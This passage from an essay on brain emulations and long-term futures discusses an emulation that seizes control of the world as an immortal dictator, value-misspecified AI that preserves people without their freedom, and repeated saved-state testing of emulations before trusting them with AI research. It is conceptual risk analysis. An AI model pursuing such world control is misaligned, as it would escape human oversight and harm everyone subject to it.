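The correction would hardly matter if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* credits Bostrom with one argument for this, that many sufficiently good civilizations might improve over time until they were close to the best possible. Drifted emulations who kept half of their concern for others might then recover the rest. The paper rejects this argument, partly by imagining an immortal dictator who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid learning it in case it changed what he wanted. An emulation who took control of the world could be such a dictator. The paper also lists decisions that could become permanent this century, including whether to create a world government and what legal rights digital beings have.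 An emulation civilization would have to make both decisions early, and the people who made them might still be in office thousands of subjective years later.

Emulations can be cruel in ways that an indifferent machine would not be, but some participants in online debates about emulation argue that careful attempts to build a good AI carry a similar danger. A small error in a design meant to capture human values could leave out one essential value or apply the right values wrongly. An AI that cared about keeping people alive but not about their freedom could be worse than one that didn't care about them at all. A future worse than extinction is therefore possible without emulation first, though emulation first may well make it more likely.

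R also leaves out harm to the emulations, who would be most of the population. Bradley and Saad see a conflict between making a mind safe and treating it well, and the same conflict arises in Salamon's proposal to test an emulation repeatedly from a saved state. More trials would give better grounds for trusting the emulation with AI research, but each trial would put another copy of the same person through the situation being tested.
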